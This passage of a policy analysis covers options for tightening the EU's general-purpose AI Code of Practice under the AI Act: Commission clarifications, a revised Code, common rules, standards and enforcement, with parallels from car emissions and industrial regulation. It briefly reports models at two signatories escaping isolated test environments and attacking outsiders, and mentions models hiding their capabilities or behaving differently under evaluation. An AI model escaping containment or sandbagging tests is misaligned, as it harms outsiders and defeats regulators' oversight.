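The AI Office can get outside help with this work. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission has also opened three channels for outside information: a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test can save officials weeks of work, though AI Office staff still have to judge whether the information is right.

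The shortage of staff also affects common rules, because time officials spend on individual cases is time they can't spend drafting technical rules. The cases would, however, show them which safeguards companies actually use.

### How the Commission is clarifying the Code

The Commission can make the Code more precise without amending it. The best example so far is the Commission's report of 28 October 2026 on commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk within a company.

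The report concentrates on the measure that needs the most clarification, which names four responsibilities:

- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company manages systemic risk, which is typically a task for a board committee.
- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks from day to day, including the response to incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the people who own the risks and checking on their work.
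- **Risk assurance** means giving the board an independent opinion on whether the whole arrangement works.

A company could assign all four on paper without changing anything in practice. If the head of research both owned a model's risks and provided assurance about them, the arrangement would be nearly useless. The report addresses such problems with its checklist, which draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and it sets priorities for carrying out the whole commitment.

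The report's legal weight is uncertain. It lists the Commission's digital department as its author, but it is written as a study, with a research question and recommendations. It probably carries less weight than the July 2025 guidelines, which themselves do not bind providers. A signatory that ignored the checklist would not automatically break the Code. But it would need a better explanation for any arrangement the checklist warns against, because the AI Office could hardly dismiss its own department's advice.

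### A revised Code or a technical standard

A report like this cannot remove a loose provision, such as the exception for similarly safe models, because that would take a revision of the Code. The first update is due by the summer of 2027, and the original Code took more than nine months from the opening meeting to the final text. At the same pace, a full redraft that began in December 2026 would finish in September 2027, so to meet the deadline the Commission would need to start soon or make a smaller update.

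The autumn's official meetings give only weak clues about the Commission's plans. Uuk's summaries list no item on revising the Code at either a November meeting of the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, or the AI Board meeting two days later. Both meetings did discuss the state of the technology, and the AI Office's presentation to the Forum covered new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission would need the same evidence to justify revising the Code or finding it no longer adequate.

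A harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models is probably further away. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems, seven months before negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models. A standard for those models therefore depends on a separate request, and standards bodies usually take years to finish a standard.

### What is known about signatories' compliance

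There is little evidence about compliance with the Code. OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, and *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered that account on 31 July 2026. The account gives the AI Office specific claims to check, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI complies, because a company is unlikely to publicise the commitments it has failed to meet.

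The evidence on training content is clearer, and it is unfavourable. Euractiv reports that many developers have published only sketchy summaries of it or none. Article 53 requires these summaries, although the Code leaves them to the Commission's template. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while the Commission listed only 21 signatories in September, so about ten or more of the recipients had not signed. No public information shows how the rest divide between signatories that fell short and companies outside the Code.

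The summer's incidents are harder to interpret. The Code lists isolated environments among its security measures and requires signatories to assess the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, yet two signatories had models that escaped and attacked outsiders. This does not prove that either company broke a commitment, because a flaw that nobody knew about can defeat reasonable precautions. To decide, the AI Office would need to know whether the companies had considered such an escape in advance, how they had tested the isolation, and how quickly they noticed that it had failed.

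It would also need to know when they reported it. The Code gives signatories five days to make their first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. According to 高, Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post". But Euractiv links to one of its earlier articles, whose URL indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the blog post appeared, in which case it may still have met the deadline.

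### Calls to enforce the Code rather than tighten it

The incidents led mainly to calls for enforcement. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In November, three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the three organisations. According to Uuk, the letter was a call for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

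The letter's signatories also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. They are criticizing how the Code works in practice, but they want better checks, not a stricter text. Their other two points concern a new international body for AI and the benefits for European companies. Uuk's summary of the four points includes no call for common rules.

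Virkkunen has made a similar argument. She told dpa that some companies were under competitive pressure and might release products they had not tested enough. She added that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous. She was asking companies to be more careful under the existing rules.

Enforcement is a sensible place to start because it should show whether OpenAI and Anthropic broke the Code or the Code required too little. Evidence that it required too little would be some of the best yet for finding the Code inadequate.

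## Whether common rules, or the threat of them, would raise the industry floor

If the Commission concludes that the Code requires too little, it will have to decide what stricter rules should contain. Four candidates are independent evaluation of every new frontier model, a risk limit set by the Commission, a minimum level of security, and official approval before release. Common rules can specify the duties in Articles 53 and 55 but cannot add to them, so each candidate needs a basis in Article 55.

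### Mandatory independent evaluation

The Code already makes outside evaluation the default. A common rule would narrow the exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that cannot find evaluators, and it would extend the requirement to providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. It would change little for a signatory releasing a much more capable model.

Article 55 could probably support a common rule requiring external testing. *Recital 114* refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A provider would argue that this leaves the choice to the company. The Commission could reply that common rules may define when external testing is appropriate, for example when a model clearly outperforms the provider's earlier releases. A rule that also covered minor updates would be harder to defend as proportionate.

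*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025), suggests that the exception for similarly safe models may not matter much, because companies want each release to stand out. This argument is only partly convincing, because the Code compares models one risk at a time. A company could advertise a large improvement in mathematics and still maintain that the model does not increase the risk from pathogens. The exception would be harder to claim for cyberattack risk, since a model that writes better software is usually better at attacking it.

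A rule with no exception for a shortage of evaluators could create a market for quick, undemanding tests. The Commission could avoid this by having the AI Office test a model when no suitable evaluator is available, as the Code's first draft allowed.

### A risk limit set by the regulator

Under the Code, each company defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk it can accept. A common rule could set one limit for every company, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. This would go far beyond the Code, because it would take the most important safety decision away from the company.

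Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks might support such a limit, but a legal challenge would have a real chance of succeeding, because deciding how much risk to accept looks like a political choice for legislators.

A fixed limit also works only if models can be tested against it reliably. Virkkunen said in October 2026 that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). If a model can hide its capabilities during a test, it can pass however strict the limit is.

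In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers make judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. Lena's less ambitious proposal is a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible without dictating them. Common rules could similarly require every provider to report its results on the same scale, while leaving the release decision to the company. Such rules would be much easier to defend in court, and the AI Office could see when two companies had drawn different conclusions from the same result.

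### A minimum security level

Of the candidate rules, one on cybersecurity has the firmest legal basis. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and defining "adequate" would be a typical use of an implementing act. *Recital 115*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that protection should, if appropriate, cover the model's entire lifecycle.

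Under the Code, companies are already expected to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A common rule could go further by requiring protection against state attackers for the most capable models, or by ending the exemption for models less capable than one that anyone can download. It could also require regular outside security reviews. Samwald and colleagues call for such reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company would probably be the one to judge that.

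A security rule would do little about downloadable models after their release, because anyone can get them without stealing them. Many of the providers outside the Code release their models this way, so a security rule would have a limited effect on them, even though it has the best legal basis. It might not cover incidents like those of July 2026 either. Article 55's cybersecurity duty is about protecting the model, so a rule on isolating test environments, which would mainly protect outsiders from the model, would fit better under the duty to mitigate risks from a model's development.

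### Prior approval

Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a licensing system, because Article 55 could not support one and the Code does not require approval.

A weaker rule could give the AI Office time to read a company's report before release. The Code requires a company to finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, but the report on the model can arrive on release day, or sometimes later. Torchio and Goodger want a revised Code to require interim reports before deployment. A common rule might also require them, though a provider could object that Article 55 requires it to report only serious incidents.

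Even a short notice period without a veto would help. The AI Office could use the time to decide whether to run its own evaluation, and it would know about a problem before millions of people had started using the model.

### What binding rules would add

The best argument for common rules is that they would bind every provider. At present, the AI Office has to judge separately how Meta and each Chinese developer meet their duties. With common rules, it could check whether each company had followed them. Common rules would also make it easier to show that a company had been negligent.

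A signatory that wants to spend less on testing can currently withdraw from the Code and argue that its cheaper method is adequate. Common rules, imposed through an implementing act, would also remove that option, which matters most when companies are racing to release models.

Common rules would improve practices most at the weakest providers. A rule requiring outside evaluators would cost Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fairly little, because these companies already use them.

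The effect of common rules, or the threat of them, depends on enforcement. A developer with no office or revenue in the EU may ignore a fine, and the Commission cannot recall copies of a model already downloaded. But if the Commission has ordered a model's withdrawal, platforms may be reluctant to host it and European companies may be reluctant to build on it.

### Whether the threat would improve a revised code

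The Commission might get some of these benefits without adopting common rules, because refusing to sign a code is less attractive if stricter binding rules may follow.

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models this kind of bargain as a company comparing the cost of a voluntary measure with the expected cost of legislation. For example, a provider might expect a binding evaluation rule to cost it €20 million a year. If it sees a 30% chance that the Commission will propose the rule, and a 50% chance that the rule will then survive the committee and the courts, the expected cost is €3 million a year, and the provider should accept a voluntary measure that costs less. Doubt about the Commission's legal power therefore weakens the threat even before any case reaches a court.

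There is decent evidence that such threats can work. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) measured the threat of regulation in US states by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut toxic emissions more where the threat was greater. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied the European plastics and paper industries, and found that the threat of legislation was important in getting companies to regulate themselves.

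Getting companies to sign a code is easier than getting them to follow it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied a voluntary programme that the US chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster. Its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. The programme had no real sanctions at the time, so it could attract companies that were more interested in its reputation than in meeting its obligations.

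In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, but less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. If this applies to AI companies, the Commission should rely more on close supervision than on warnings that it may impose common rules under Article 56(9).

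The threat of common rules also works poorly on some of the important companies. OpenAI or Google might welcome common rules that require Meta to do what they already do. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has less reason to make concessions to save the Code. The threat is most useful against a signatory that wants to keep a particular loophole and expects common rules to close it.

The best time to use the threat of common rules would be the code's revision, due by the summer of 2027. On two of the three readings of Article 56(9), the Commission could impose common rules if it found the revised code inadequate. It could publish its minimum expectations before drafting starts, so that providers know which weaknesses would lead to that finding.

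### Political support and opposition

The legal doubts would matter less if the Commission had strong political backing, but in the autumn of 2026 its leaders had not decided whether they wanted more regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of acting if other countries did not follow.

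Some European politicians and governments are pressing for stronger action. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Other members have proposed adding liability rules. Martino Lena notes that Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Bede reported in *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács called on 1 December for an international agreement on safe AI development. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. The initiative has 20 other signatories and the EU's support.

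These ideas suggest that some governments would vote for common rules, though none of the ideas depends on such rules. The Commission could adopt a draft without a majority in favour, but a draft that Germany and France both opposed would probably never reach a vote.

The United States is a bigger obstacle. Torchio and Goodger report that the US administration tried to influence the Code in 2025, and that technology companies repeatedly threatened not to sign it. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from entering the country. Binding rules that applied mainly to American companies could provoke similar entry bans or new tariffs.

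That pressure may ease. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Virkkunen expects countries that now reject regulation to reconsider fairly soon. But the push for a pact could delay common rules, because the Commission may not want to start a dispute with Washington while it seeks an agreement.

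### Slow adoption and limited expertise

Common rules would probably take one to two years to adopt. The Commission would have to justify a finding of inadequacy, draft the rules, consult on them and take them through the committee, and companies would then need time to adapt. Frontier developers may release several models in that time, so the rules could be outdated when they take effect. The Commission could reduce this problem by regulating how evaluations are conducted instead of requiring particular tests. A rule that evaluators must be independent and have enough time stays relevant much longer than a list of benchmarks.

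The Commission also has few people who could write such rules, and they are the same people who supervise the companies. Torchio and Goodger contrast the AI Office with the UK AI Security Institute, which had about 250 employees in 2025. According to InternetUA, Virkkunen says proper testing requires highly qualified specialists, experience and time.

The Commission could, however, copy most of the Code's safety and security chapter into an implementing act and tighten the few provisions it had found inadequate. Companies that already followed the Code would have little to relearn, and the committee would be voting on a revised version of a text the member states had endorsed. Some commitments would need rewriting, because a company can agree to more in a voluntary code than Article 55 lets the Commission impose.

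A failed attempt to impose common rules could lower the industry floor. The Commission must first find the Code inadequate, and signatories could then no longer rely on it. If a court later annulled the common rules, the industry would have neither, and every provider would have to propose its own means of compliance. Some would propose doing less than they do now. The Commission could limit the damage by finding a revised code inadequate before it takes effect, while signatories continue to follow the old one.

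### Delayed releases and low standards

Stricter rules may lead companies to release models later in the EU, or not at all. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products built on the models.

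The industry floor is the minimum for models on the EU market, so a company does not lower it by keeping a weakly tested model out of the EU. But doing so does not improve the company's safeguards, and a dangerous model can harm Europeans from servers elsewhere. Most large companies would probably comply eventually, because the EU has about 450 million people and a company normally tests a model once for all markets. Companies are most tempted to stay away when rules cause long delays, which is a good reason to prefer outside evaluation to a waiting period of several months.

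Binding rules could also set a low standard. Officials who need a majority and want to avoid a lawsuit may require only what most companies already do. Providers would then treat that as sufficient, and each later improvement would need another vote. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so its standard rises without a vote as methods improve. Common rules that replaced this requirement with a fixed list of tests could end up weaker than the Code. The Commission can avoid this by keeping the state-of-the-art requirement and adding fixed minimums. It could also set a review date, though officials would still need the time and votes to update the rules.

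### Carmakers and CO2 emissions

The EU has replaced a voluntary agreement with binding rules before. In 1998, the European carmakers' association ACEA promised to reduce average CO2 emissions from new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. The Commission warned that it would consider legislation if the carmakers failed. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry achieved roughly 70% of the promised reduction.

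Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 then set a binding average of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for carmakers that exceeded their individual targets. The industry reached that level in 2013, and the average in 2015 was about 120 grams. Average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary agreement and by nearly 5 grams a year after 2008.

This supports the view that binding rules achieve more than promises backed by a distant threat. But high fuel prices and the financial crisis also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, because carmakers had learned to do well in them. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real fuel consumption grew from about 9% for cars sold in 2001 to about 42% for those sold in 2015.

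The comparison with AI fails mainly because car emissions have a standard unit. Emissions of 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre clearly missed the target of 140, whereas the Code has no common measure of risk and its drafters removed its performance indicators. Parliament and the Council also adopted the car rules as a full law, so the legislators themselves made the political choice of a limit.

### Best available techniques for industry

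The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 is a closer legal parallel. Companies, governments and environmental groups exchange information about the best available techniques for controlling pollution in an industry. The Commission then adopts conclusions by implementing act, after a vote under the examination procedure. National authorities must normally set permit limits that keep each plant within the emission levels in the conclusions, and plants have four years to comply. Under the previous law, authorities only had to take similar documents into account.

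The 2017 conclusions on large power plants show how much an implementing act can tighten limits. The directive allowed large existing coal-fired plants a monthly average of 200 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre. The conclusions generally set a maximum yearly average of 130. Sulphur dioxide and dust emissions from large combustion plants fell by more than 80% between 2004 and 2019, according to the European Environment Agency. The 2017 conclusions cannot have caused most of that fall, because plants had until 2021 to comply. Earlier limits and the decline of coal explain much of it.

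The same case shows the risks. The review began in 2011, so ten years passed before the limits took full effect. The draft passed with the support of states representing just over 65% of the EU's population, over the opposition of Germany, Poland and others. Poland sued, and in January 2021 the General Court annulled the conclusions because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rule. The Court kept them in force for up to a year, giving the Commission time to readopt them.

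The parallel has limits. The directive expressly requires the Commission to turn technical conclusions into emission levels, and Article 56(9) contains no similar requirement for AI risk. Engineers agree fairly well on what a sulphur filter does, but there is less agreement about AI safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. National authorities inspect the plants, whereas the AI Office would have to supervise all the providers itself.

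### The disinformation code and X

A company can leave a code it has signed, as Twitter, now X, did with the EU's code on disinformation. It signed the strengthened version of 2022 and withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. That version had 34 signatories and 128 measures, covering areas such as advertising, fake accounts and fact-checking. Its results are hard to judge because it had almost no numerical targets.

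X still had to comply with the Digital Services Act after leaving the EU's disinformation code. The act's duties began to apply to X in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings that December. It did not fine X until December 2025, more than two years after the duties took effect. The €120 million fine was for misleading paid checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and inadequate data access for researchers, not for disinformation.

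Other platforms stayed in the code but reduced their commitments. In January 2025, shortly before the code became part of the Digital Services Act's system, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments. Companies may promise less when a regulator gives a voluntary code more legal weight, and the same could happen if the Commission signalled that it would turn the AI Code into common rules.

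The comparison is weaker in other respects. Disinformation raises free speech questions that hardly arise when a company tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, so courts and the public may accept stricter rules for AI. The Digital Services Act also has no equivalent of Article 56(9), so the Commission could not have responded to X's departure by imposing common rules on disinformation.

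### Other ways to raise the floor

The Commission has several alternatives to common rules. The speeds in this table are estimates, based where possible on how long similar measures have taken:

| Route | Legal force | Reach | Likely speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Binding | All providers | One to two years | Doubt about the power, and the need to find the Code inadequate first |
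| Revised Code | Voluntary, but recognised as a way to show compliance | Signatories, with some influence on others | About a year | Providers can refuse to sign |
| Stricter interpretation | Not binding | Mainly signatories | Weeks to months | Cannot turn an option into a duty |
| Case-by-case enforcement | Binding | One provider at a time | Months for information, perhaps two years for a fine | Staff and evidence |
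| Harmonised standard | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Any provider that follows it | Several years | The Commission has delayed the work |
| Amending the Act | Binding | All providers | Eight months at best, probably much longer | Agreement between Parliament and the Council |

Interpreting the Code more strictly is the quickest option. Stricter interpretation has no legal force, but it may still affect what signatories do, because they accepted in the Code's recitals that its measures should be read in light of their purpose and the AI Office's guidance. The AI Office could therefore explain that a company that offers outside evaluators too little money or access has not searched for them properly. Meta has not accepted this principle, so guidance on the Code binds it even less.

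The Commission can enforce the AI Act against Meta, and it is preparing for contested cases. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft implementing regulation on how the Commission will evaluate models, select independent experts and protect companies' procedural rights. An enforcement decision would bind only the company concerned. But if the company appealed and the EU courts interpreted Article 55 strictly, every provider would have to follow that interpretation. This could raise the industry floor without a committee vote, though it might take years and the Commission could lose.

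A revised Code can close loopholes that interpretation cannot. It can also go further than common rules could, since companies may agree to do more than the law requires. But it can be only as strict as the most reluctant company whose signature the Commission wants to keep will accept.

Harmonised standards are the least useful route in the near term. The Commission has delayed work on them to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach*. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list published by the Portuguese government, includes the binding alternative, common specifications, among the Commission's options. The delay affects these too, because the Commission can adopt them only after the standards process has failed.

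A standard weaker than the Code could even lower the floor, because companies would gain a presumption of conformity by following it, which would give signatories a reason to switch. The Commission should be cautious about citing a standard that allows less outside evaluation than the Code, even if this means waiting longer for a stronger one.

Amending the Act is the only way to introduce prior approval and the safest way to set a common risk limit. Parliament and the Council could also remove the date that makes Article 56(9) uncertain. But reopening the Act would let governments propose weaker rules, as France did during the omnibus negotiations when it asked for a higher compute threshold for systemic risk.
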